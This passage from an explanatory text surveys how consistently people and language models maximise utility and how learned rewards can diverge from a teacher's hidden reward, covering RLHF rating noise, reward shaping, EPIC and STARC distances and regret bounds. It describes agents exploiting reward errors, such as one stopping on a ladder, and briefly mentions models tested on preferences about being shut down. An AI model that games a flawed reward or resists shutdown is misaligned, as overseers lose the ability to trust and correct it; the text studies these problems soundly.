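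In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) counted the people whose choices fitted utility maximization exactly. They showed 308 people 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each, without feedback. A random draw at the end determined which decision paid out. People could postpone a choice, but if the draw picked that decision, they had to choose then and lost 50 pence or cents.

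| Choices fit | First round | Last round | All five rounds, allowing ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some ranking | 34% | 57.5% | 26% |
| Expected utility | 24% | 40% | 17% |

Dohmen and Gerasimou allowed no ties in the single-round figures. For all five rounds together, they counted lotteries as equally good if a person chose different ones from the same menu on different occasions. Without these ties, the figures in the last column fall to 11% and 10%.

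People who answered at random would almost never do this well. Even without postponement, a round has 663,552 possible patterns of answers. There are only 5,040 ways to rank seven lotteries, so random answers would fit a ranking less than 0.8% of the time.

Dohmen and Gerasimou tested expected utility with lotteries that have closely related odds. Three of the lotteries offer 0, 10 or 20 pounds or euros, and each pays 12 on average.

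| Lottery | Chance of 0 | Chance of 10 | Chance of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Intermediate | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| Riskiest | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Going from the safest lottery to the intermediate one moves 10 percentage points of probability away from the prize of 10, split equally between the highest and lowest prizes. Going on to the riskiest lottery moves another 20 points in the same way. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers the safest lottery to the intermediate one must therefore prefer the intermediate one to the riskiest. This is the same principle as Lim and Strzalecki's axiom about differences between lotteries. In the first round, 36% of people violated this principle, and in the last round 26% did.

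Of the 255 people whose choices over all five rounds didn't fit expected utility, 228 (89%) made choices that didn't fit any ranking either. So violations of the independence axiom alone can't explain most of these failures.

In the budget experiments that Echenique, Imai and Saito analysed, only 0.1% of people fitted risk-averse expected utility exactly. A budget is a harder test than a short menu because the buyer picks a point on a line, and buying even slightly more of the more expensive of two equally likely assets is a violation. Each person also faced 25 budgets, and risk-seeking choices counted as failures. The gap between 0.1% and 17% is therefore due more to differences between the tests than to differences between the people.

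### Ratings used to train language models

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons or ratings of responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how stable such ratings are in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted a pair of similar items rated by the same person as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. By this standard, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. These rates aren't comparable with those for gambles, because a 15-point change in a rating needn't reverse any choice.

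In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In 25 of the 44, the content gave people little basis for an opinion, so Ghafouri and colleagues classify them as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people who have no real opinion. They classify another 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model might look balanced one day and evasive another.

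In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100, and a similar request in different words 0. For three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points lower than the other half's. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is a bias that won't average out. They may be right, but the scale could produce some of the same pattern, because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They leave open whether removing these raters would improve a model trained on the data.

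### Language models comparing outcomes

How often a language model repeats its answer is less informative than it is for a person, because the sampling temperature partly controls it. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that when a model has to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), its choices follow the logit formula exactly. The model's internal scores for the possible answers act as the utilities, and the temperature is the noise scale. If two options' scores differ by 1, two answers to the same question will agree 61% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 96% of the time at 0.25. As the temperature approaches zero, agreement approaches 100%, however small the difference in scores.

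A better test of consistency is whether a model's choices fit a ranking. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a coffee mug or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order, and fitted utilities with normally distributed noise. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of preferences on pairs not used for fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle.

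These figures average preferences over both orders, which can hide a good deal of inconsistency. In a public discussion of the paper, one reader reran some questions on GPT-4o-mini. The model had to choose between receiving $30 and a person being saved from a terminal illness. It chose the money 68% of the time when that option came second, but almost never when it came first. Its explanation suggested that it was comparing two pieces of news and did not account for the person dying if it took the money. When the reader made this explicit, the model chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time in either order.

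Averaged over the two orders, the original wording gives a 66% preference for saving the person. With normal noise, that is a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with about 3.1 for the new wording's 99.9% preference. The new wording made the gap more than seven times as large without changing which outcome was preferred. The paper's first author replied that GPT-4o-mini always saved the person when he tried the original question, and that other wordings had given similar results. But the reader also found that the clearer wording greatly weakened GPT-4o's apparent preferences between people of different nationalities and religions.

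Buchanan and Foster found a similar combination of stable rankings and unstable distances between options. They tested twelve models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba on choices between financial assets. A typical question offers a choice between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models' rankings were almost perfectly consistent, and the models avoided assets with both a lower return and a higher risk. But changing an option's place in the menu could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third asset could change the relative odds of choosing the other two. These changes affected the models' choices mainly when two assets were nearly equally good.

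All twelve models were risk-averse, though to different degrees. The assets were described only by the average and spread of their returns, so the results show how well the models' choices fit a ranking, not whether the models maximise expected utility.

### Language models choosing between gambles

Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They compared the utility that a model's choices implied for each lottery with the average utility of its outcomes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, and its size had a correlation of −0.87 with scores on a standard test of knowledge. This test matters because utility differences inferred from choice frequencies needn't match the ones that govern choices between gambles.

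In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether several families of models satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied these axioms more often than models that didn't. The non-reasoning models violated them so often that Tak and colleagues considered it pointless to estimate their utilities. They studied a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail.

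When Qwen3-4B chose between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched almost exactly where their expected values were equal. The best-fitting exponent was about 1, the same as Teacher A's. The model also weighted outcomes almost exactly by their stated probabilities. However, it strongly preferred known to unknown probabilities, which subjective expected utility doesn't allow.

Qwen3-4B's preferences were easy to change. When the prompt told the model to act afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the expected gain. Tak and colleagues also induced fear by altering the model's internal activations. This had a smaller effect, which still depended on the expected gain. Both methods reduced compliance with the axioms only slightly. A learner could therefore recover a utility function that works well for one prompt and badly for another.

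In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) estimated utility functions from decisions about work. They offered Llama, GPT and Claude models 512 sequences of nine programming contracts. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Before accepting or declining a contract, the model had to state its probability of success. If losing $1 has utility 0 and gaining $1 has utility 1, a model that maximises expected utility accepts when this probability exceeds its utility of breaking even. The lowest probability at which the model accepts therefore gives this utility, like the emergency doctor's threshold for treatment. The threshold is 0.5 for a risk-neutral model and higher for a risk-averse one.

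The models' decisions were approximately consistent with expected utility, given the probabilities they stated. But all the models were overconfident, so many of their decisions were poor. Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, which raised its profits, although its stated confidence fell much less.

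Barkan and colleagues see this as a sign of strong risk aversion. Another possibility is that Claude's stated probabilities no longer matched the beliefs behind its decisions. The estimated utility depends heavily on which probabilities are used. Suppose a model accepts a contract only if it puts its chance of success at 80% or more, but succeeds in just half of the borderline cases. The stated probability implies a utility of 0.8 for breaking even, while the actual success rate implies 0.5, which would make the model risk-neutral.

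### Are violations mistakes?

People who violate the axioms may have made mistakes that they would want to correct. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested this in an experiment published in 2022. They asked subjects which of several axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries in ways that might conflict with those axioms. Subjects whose choices did conflict could reconsider. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their lottery choices to do so.

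A survey of 596 Cornell students took a similar approach, using hypothetical decisions about retirement savings. It showed students where their answers conflicted, then asked whether the original choices were mistakes and how they wanted to change them. On average, the revised answers were closer to expected utility. Some students may have made changes because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Even so, a revision helps show which of the conflicting answers was the mistake.

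People also correct some violations without prompting. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, the share of people who violated transitivity fell from 25% in the first round to 12% in the last. The share who violated independence fell only from 32% to 25%, a change that could be due to chance. Spicer and colleagues' subjects showed that people can become more consistent by settling on a simple rule, without getting closer to expected utility. A learner who uses only later answers will therefore have less noise, but may be measuring a habit that people formed during the experiment.

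### Do people follow a different theory?

If people violate expected utility in the same way every time, they may be following another theory. The usual evidence of such a pattern is the common-ratio effect. Many people prefer 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice has the same prizes as the first, with both probabilities divided by four, so someone who maximises expected utility would choose the same prize both times.

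But random misjudgement can produce the same pattern, because it affects the second question more. Suppose a person maximises expected utility, with a utility of 0 for nothing, 0.85 for 3,000 and 1 for 4,000. The option with the smaller prize then has the higher expected utility in both questions, by 0.05 in the first and 0.0125 in the second. With logit noise of scale 0.05, the person chooses it 73% of the time in the first question and 56% of the time in the second. They make the typical pair of choices 32% of the time and the opposite pair 15% of the time, so the violations look systematic even though the person's preferences obey expected utility.

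In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people what amounts would make two options equally good. For example, a participant might state the sure amount that is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and then the amount that, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Someone who maximises expected utility has the same true answer to both questions. Noise makes the answers vary, but under common assumptions it doesn't make one systematically higher than the other. The 900 online participants showed no systematic common-ratio preference in these valuations, but they did show the common-ratio effect when they chose between pairs of options.

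*Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. When people ranked lotteries instead of choosing between pairs, much of the common-ratio effect disappeared, though other violations of expected utility remained. Wakker and Deneffe found that different methods give different utilities for the same outcomes. This is also hard to explain by random noise alone, because the standard gamble gave utilities that were too high at every step. Theories other than expected utility may therefore still be needed, but the common-ratio effect is weaker evidence for them than it seemed.

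Like expected utility, most other theories can't explain people whose choices fit no ranking. Cumulative prospect theory, for example, weights probabilities differently but still gives each lottery a single value, so its predictions without noise always fit a ranking. Replacing expected utility with such a theory would not be enough to explain the choices of the 228 people in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment who fitted no ranking.

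### Do people lack a preference?

Another possibility is that people don't satisfy the completeness axiom. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that someone who can't compare two options but has to pick one may pick differently the next time. A learner that assumes completeness would treat this as a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that an AI system that learns from people's choices should allow for incomplete preferences.

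Suppose Teacher D partly agrees with both Teacher A and Teacher B, and prefers one lottery to another only if both of them do. Given a choice between X and a gamble that might yield Z, D prefers X if the chance of Z is below 25% and the gamble if it is above 50%. Between those probabilities, D has no preference and tosses a coin. A logit fit to evenly spread questions would put D's utility for X at about 0.375, halfway between A's and B's, and treat the coin tosses as noise.

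Savage's small-bonus test shows that D isn't indifferent. Raising the chance of Z from 35% to 36% would give an indifferent person a clear preference, but D remains undecided up to 50%. A learner could distinguish this indecision from logit errors because D's answers stay evenly split over a wide range of probabilities, whereas logit errors would make the split change gradually.

But the learner couldn't distinguish D from someone whose tastes change at random, following A's utilities half the time and B's the other half. Both choosers take the option that A and B prefer when A and B agree, and are equally likely to take either option when A and B disagree. No number of forced choices between pairs of lotteries will tell them apart, so to find out whether D has a preference, the learner has to let D decline to choose.

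Dohmen and Gerasimou let their subjects postpone choices. In each round, 15% or 16% of people postponed at least one choice, mostly on the harder menus. Leaving out the postponed choices raised the share of people whose choices fitted a ranking from 34% to 39% in the first round, and from 57.5% to 68.5% in the last. Many people therefore contradicted themselves even though they could have declined to choose. However, postponing could cost money, brought no new information and only delayed the decision, so people who had no preference may often have guessed instead. They also cite three earlier experiments in which people were significantly more consistent when they didn't have to choose.

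People who rate chatbot responses usually have to give an answer too. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses one response 75% of the time, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference. But they object that the same percentage can come from someone who has no view, or who is reacting to the wording or the order. They suggest repeating a few items and rewording others, which would help identify these cases without the need to check every rating. Repetition wouldn't reveal raters who understand the question differently, such as one who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when others take it to mean "emotionally supportive".

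A language model that always picks the first option presents a similar problem. Mazeika and colleagues' method would record a tie, because the model picks each outcome half the time. Slightly improving one outcome would help here too. An indifferent model should then choose the improved outcome in both positions, but a model that can't compare the two may still pick whichever comes first.

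## When a learned utility matches a teacher's hidden reward

The amount of hidden reward a learner loses by acting on a teacher's utilities depends on how it uses them. Picking the best item from a list requires a much less exact match between the utilities and the reward than choosing between gambles or planning many steps ahead.

### Three grades of match

A learned utility function can match the hidden reward to different degrees:

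- Same order: both functions rank the sure outcomes identically.
- Same preferences over lotteries: both rank every lottery identically, which means that one function is a positive affine transformation of the other.
- Same best action: both pick the same option in every decision the learner will actually face.

A match on all lotteries guarantees a match on order and on best actions. A match on order guarantees a match on best actions only when every option is a sure outcome. A match on best actions guarantees neither of the others, and it can fail when the decisions change. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A, but if A is blocked, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

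Regret measures the loss from a mismatch as the expected hidden reward of the best available option minus that of the option the learner picks. The table shows the regret of a learner that has recovered Teacher B's utilities perfectly.

| Decision | Best by hidden reward | Best by B's utilities | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y or Z for sure | Z | Z | 0 |
| Y or a 90% chance of Z | Gamble | Gamble | 0 |
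| Y or a 70% chance of Z | Gamble | Y | 6 |
| X or a 40% chance of Z | Gamble | X | 15 |

B's utilities rank outcomes in the same order as the hidden reward but imply different preferences over lotteries. Whether they give the same best action depends on the decision.

The number of wrong choices is a poor measure of the total loss. Suppose the learner makes many choices between X and a chance of Z, with the chance drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. It picks the wrong option whenever the chance is between 25% and 50%, which is a quarter of the time. But it loses only about 3 points per choice on average, because many of these mistakes are between options of similar value.

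### Which function the learner should want

The learner inferred B's utilities correctly. They differ from the hidden reward because B is risk-averse, and B's choices alone are not enough to establish this. A teacher who valued X at 50 points and Y at 80 and maximised expected reward would make the same choices as B. If the learner has separate information that B maximises the expected square root of reward, it can square B's utilities to recover the hidden reward up to scale.

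If the learner is choosing for B, and B will live with the result, B's utilities are usually the better guide. For B, going from 0 to 25 points is worth as much as going from 25 to 100, so B has a good reason to prefer X to a 40% chance of Z. But if B's caution comes from misjudging probabilities, the learner would be copying a mistake that B might want it to correct.

If the reward is the goal, such as a score that an experimenter wants to maximise, B's caution only lowers the expected reward. The loss is clearest when the decision repeats. Suppose the learner chooses 100 times between X and a 40% chance of Z, and the gambles are independent. Taking X every time earns 2,500 points. Gambling every time earns 4,000 on average, and the chance of earning less than 2,500 is below one in a thousand.

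B might also want the learner to gamble in this case. If B cares about the square root of the total, always gambling has an expected utility of about 63, compared with 50 for always taking X. A learner that applied B's utilities to each choice separately would then go against B's wishes. The learner therefore needs to know whether the teacher's utilities apply to single outcomes or to everything that happens over a longer period.

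### From whole histories to step rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to maximise the total of the numerical rewards it receives after each step. A teacher may instead have preferences over complete sequences of events, called histories. Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out when step rewards can represent such preferences in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022).

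If the teacher's preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). The learner can then define the reward for a step as how much the step increases the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that happened before the step. If B's utility is the square root of total points, a gain of 100 adds 10 to B's utility when B has nothing, but only 4.1 when B already has 100.

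For the reward to depend only on the current step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two histories and add the same step t to the beginning of each. The axiom requires this to multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when

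u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. Applying this formula repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a sum of step rewards:

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

If γ is always 1, this is a plain total. If γ is a constant below 1, later rewards count for less, as in the discounted totals that reinforcement learning often uses.

B's preferences over totals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose B has no points and can receive either 100 for sure or a coin toss between 0 and 400. The square root of 100 is 10, and the square roots of 0 and 400 average 10, so B is indifferent. If B first receives 100 points, the sure option leads to a total of 200 and the coin toss to 100 or 500. The sure option now has a utility of 14.1 and the coin toss an expected utility of 16.2, so B prefers the coin toss, even though the same step was added to every history.

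The learner can solve this problem by including the running total in its description of each step. It can then set each step's reward to the increase in the square root of the total, and these rewards add up to B's utility.

Some goals violate the original four axioms instead. One example is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average of a second reward, such as a safety score, above some minimum. Bowling and colleagues show that this kind of goal can violate independence, because mixing an unacceptable plan with a safer one can produce an acceptable one. No vNM utility function represents such a goal.

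### Different rewards, same behaviour

Two step rewards can look very different and still lead to the same behaviour. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward without changing which policies are optimal, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s that the agent can be in. If action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the new reward is

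R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the potential is 50 at a halfway point and 0 everywhere else. The agent gets a bonus of 0.9 × 50 = 45 for reaching the halfway point. If it moves on at the next step, it loses 50, which is worth 45 after discounting. If it stays forever, it loses 5 at every step, which also adds up to 45 after discounting. The agent therefore gains nothing overall from the bonus.

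In general, the potentials at later states cancel, and the total changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy that starts from the same state gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also showed that for any addition other than shaping, there is some reward and some environment in which none of the original optimal policies remains optimal.

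Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that preferences between lotteries over whole histories determine the step reward up to positive scaling and shaping by a potential that is the same in every possible starting state. Rewards for steps that can never occur remain unknown. Scaling multiplies the utility of every history by a positive number, and shaping adds the same constant to each, so this freedom is closely related to the freedom in a vNM utility function.

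In a fixed environment, two rewards can also value outcomes differently and still rank all policies identically, provided every action has the same average reward under both. Suppose an action leads to Z or W with equal probability. Giving 100 points for Z and nothing for W averages 50 points, the same as giving 50 for either. But if the chance of Z rises to 90%, the first reward averages 90 and the second still averages 50. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned with this ambiguity may be arbitrarily wrong wherever the new environment responds differently to the agent's actions.

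### When the learner misreads what the teacher is comparing

A person can't watch an endless history, so researchers usually ask people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. They typically assume that people add up the rewards within each clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people also consider what will happen after the clip ends.

In their example, a robot must reach a treasure quickly and loses 1 point per step. One clip shows it taking a single step into a dead end, and another shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. The clips' total rewards are −1 and −2, but most people would prefer the second because it leaves the robot closer to the treasure. A learner that assumes people only add up the rewards shown will conclude that the steps towards the treasure are rewarding in themselves.

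Marklund and Van Roy compare three accounts of how people score a clip:

- Partial return is the sum of the rewards in the clip, Σr(sₜ, aₜ).
- Cumulative advantage is the sum of Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ), where Q is the expected future reward after taking the action shown and V is the expected future reward after taking the best action.
- Bootstrapped return is Σr(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T), where V(s_T) is the reward that the person expects after the clip's final state.

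Cumulative advantage takes the future into account, but it requires the person to understand the environment. Suppose a person wrongly believes the dead end is a shortcut and so prefers the clip that enters it. A learner that assumes the person knows it is a dead end will infer a large reward there. With bootstrapped return, the learner estimates r and V separately, so the mistaken belief affects V but not r.

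The table shows whether a learner that observed unlimited choices would generally learn a reward that matches the person's goals. When the person chooses by cumulative advantage, the table assumes that the learner knows how the environment works.

| What the person uses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
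| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | If the person's beliefs are correct | If the person's beliefs are correct | If the person's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption because it includes partial return as a special case, in which V is zero everywhere. The guarantee holds only if a step reward can represent the person's goals, the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, and the person expects a clip's effect on later events to fade. A simpler precaution is to compare only clips that end in the same state. The expected future is then the same for both, so V cancels out.

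An agent can fail at a task when the reward it learns differs from the teacher's. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes an agent that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from people's comparisons of clips. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward assigned value to the top of the ladder in itself, so the agent stopped there.

Even a small confusion between reward and expected future reward can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Suppose an agent waits in a hall for 98 steps on average, spends one step on a ladder, where it loses 1 point, spends one step collecting 100 points, and returns to the hall. It earns 0.99 points per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 points for each step on the ladder. Under the learned reward, completing the circuit earns 1.05 points per step and staying on the ladder earns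 5. The agent therefore stays on the ladder and loses 1 point of hidden reward per step, the worst possible result. In a similar example, Van Roy states a theorem that any fixed degree of confusion leads to the worst possible behaviour if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

### Correlation and choice accuracy

When an experimenter knows the hidden reward, the simplest measure of a match is the Pearson correlation ρ between the learned utilities and the rewards. Positive affine transformations don't affect it, so a perfect match on lotteries gives a correlation of 1. For Teacher B's utilities, it is 0.96. However, a high correlation doesn't guarantee good behaviour over many steps. For the ladder, the learned rewards of 0, 5 and 100 have a correlation above 0.99 with the true rewards of 0, −1 and 100, yet the agent does as badly as it can.

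Choice accuracy is the share of new questions on which the learned function picks the right option. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the probability that

sign[û(y) − û(y′)] = sign[r(y) − r(y′)]

for a randomly drawn pair of options, y and y′, where û is the learned function and r is the hidden reward. Experimenters can instead count how often û predicts the teacher's own answers, but the two figures may differ. B's utilities predict all of B's answers. They agree with the hidden reward on every choice between sure outcomes, but on only 75% of choices between X and a uniformly drawn chance of Z.

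### Measuring the distance between rewards

A step reward has more freedom than a utility function, because shaping can change every number without changing the best behaviour. Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, to ignore shaping. EPIC first replaces each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are states, and A is an action, all drawn at random. A potential that adds to the reward for entering a state also reduces the rewards for leaving it, so its effects cancel in this formula. EPIC then measures the Pearson distance between the adjusted rewards,

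D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is their correlation over a chosen distribution of steps. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. In a one-step choice there is nothing to shape, so EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance between the original numbers. This is 0.14 for Teacher B.

EPIC can detect differences between rewards that don't show in an agent's behaviour. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. Both favour the same route when every move succeeds, but different routes when the agent might slip. Observing agents only where every move succeeds would suggest that the rewards are equivalent, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

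Gleave and colleagues also prove that the regret from following the optimal policy for the wrong reward is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is large if either optimal policy often takes steps that are rare in the chosen distribution. The bound goes to zero as D does, but it can be very loose. For Teacher B, with equal weight on the four outcomes, it comes to more than 500 points, although nobody could lose more than 100.

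The choice of steps also matters in practice. To test EPIC, Gleave and colleagues designed a maze reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. When EPIC used steps from a randomly moving agent, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from comparisons. But an agent trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for one trained on the learned reward. Adding an expert's steps to the random agent's raised Mirage's distance to 0.397, because the mixture included the distant spot more often.

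Including every conceivable step can also cause problems. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC can evaluate a learned reward outside its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. The paper proposes a distance called DARD that accounts for how the environment works.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, develop a family of distances that also depend on the environment. A STARC distance takes three steps:

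1. Replace each reward with a standard version c(R), which removes shaping and any differences that average out, such as the two ways of rewarding an even chance of Z or W.
2. Divide each standard version by its size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

One suitable standard version is the average over next states S′ of

R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′),

where V is the expected future reward under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. For a one-step choice, STARC can use the same information as correlation. Subtracting the average from each set of numbers, dividing by its length and taking the ordinary distance gives 0.28 for Teacher B, exactly twice the EPIC distance.

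Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance d limits regret from both sides. Let J(π) be the expected total of true rewards under policy π. If the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U·(max J − min J)·d,

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. There is also a constant L, greater than zero, for which some pair of policies loses at least L·(max J − min J)·d. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret in that environment. EPIC has no such lower limit, because two rewards can rank all policies identically and still have a positive EPIC distance. Its upper limit also depends on the size of the rewards instead of on how much better one policy can be than another.

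In a test with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimating STARC in large environments is harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, probably because random errors can only add to the total. The estimates still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order.

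STARC is the better choice for an agent that will stay in a known environment. EPIC is more useful if the environment may change, since its bound applies to any environment whose steps the chosen distribution covers. No distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because regret is zero under any reward if the agent's actions have no effect.

### Low average error and high regret

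Researchers can often test a learned reward only on examples like those in its training data. Skalse and colleagues point out that good results on these examples don't guarantee good behaviour, because an agent that maximises the learned reward will seek out different situations.

Suppose W makes up 1% of the examples, and X, Y and Z make up 33% each. The learned reward is correct for X, Y and Z but gives W 101 points instead of 0. The average error is only about 1 point. But an agent that maximises the learned reward will always choose W over Z, so its regret is 100 points, the largest possible.

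The error would have been less harmful if W had been more common. For the agent to choose W over Z, the errors for the two outcomes must add up to at least 100 points. More generally, for sure outcomes,

regret ≤ average error / share of the rarest outcome.

If each of the four outcomes makes up a quarter of the examples, an average error of 1 point limits regret to 4 points.

In 2024, Lukas Fluri and co-authors proved a general version of this result for sequences of actions. If the data cover every possible step, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. How low the error must be depends on the environment and on how rare the rarest steps are. For any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow high regret, because a bad policy can rely on steps that the data rarely include, where a large error barely affects the average. The guarantee is of little use for language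 models, which can produce so many different responses that most must be extremely rare.

When developers train a language model to maximise a learned reward, they usually subtract a penalty, with weight λ, that grows as the new policy diverges from the original one. The policy that maximises this penalised reward multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r̂/λ), where r̂ is the learned reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that average prediction error doesn't directly match this use of the reward, because the policy depends on the reward through an exponential.

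Suppose the four outcomes are a model's possible responses, in the same proportions as before, and λ is 10 points. If the learned reward for W is 101, W's share rises only from 1% to about 3%, so the penalty works well. If the learned reward for W is 150, the average error is still 1.5 points, but W's share rises to 81%. Fluri and co-authors showed that a learned reward with low average error can still lead to high regret under this kind of penalty.

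Another remedy is to correct the learned reward as the agent's behaviour changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes periodically refitting the reward model to the existing comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the agent is now more likely to produce. The method significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But weighting can't supply information about responses that never appeared in the comparisons.

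### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model for choosing responses only needs to rank them correctly. People often use such a model by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same response the highest score, so the distances between scores don't matter. Teacher B's utilities would work for this purpose, since Z would score highest in any list that included it.

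The argument assumes that the order is right for every response, including rare ones, so it doesn't conflict with Fluri's result. In the example with the learned reward of 101, only W is out of order. If the model generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, it will choose W whenever W is among them. This happens about 4% of the time with four responses and about 63% of the time with 100.

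The argument also requires the score to apply to the option as a whole. If an action may lead to several outcomes, the distances between scores matter again, so Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues conclude that error-free comparisons are not enough in that case. A penalty for changing behaviour also makes distances matter, because the agent must weigh differences in reward against the penalty.

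Even when a learned utility ranks responses correctly, the distances between its scores can affect how quickly a model learns. Razin and colleagues study policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. They prove that training is slow if the scores of the model's likely responses have low variance. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3.

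Suppose a language model produces X, Y and Z equally often and almost never produces W. A reward model that scores W, X, Y and Z at 0, 0.98, 0.99 and 1 ranks them correctly. But the variance of its scores for the language model's usual responses is about 1,400 times smaller than the variance of the hidden rewards after each is divided by 100, which makes this lower bound on training time about 11 times higher. If the language model often produced W, the reward model's scores would vary much more, and this obstacle to learning would disappear.

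## Experiments in which the teacher's reward is known

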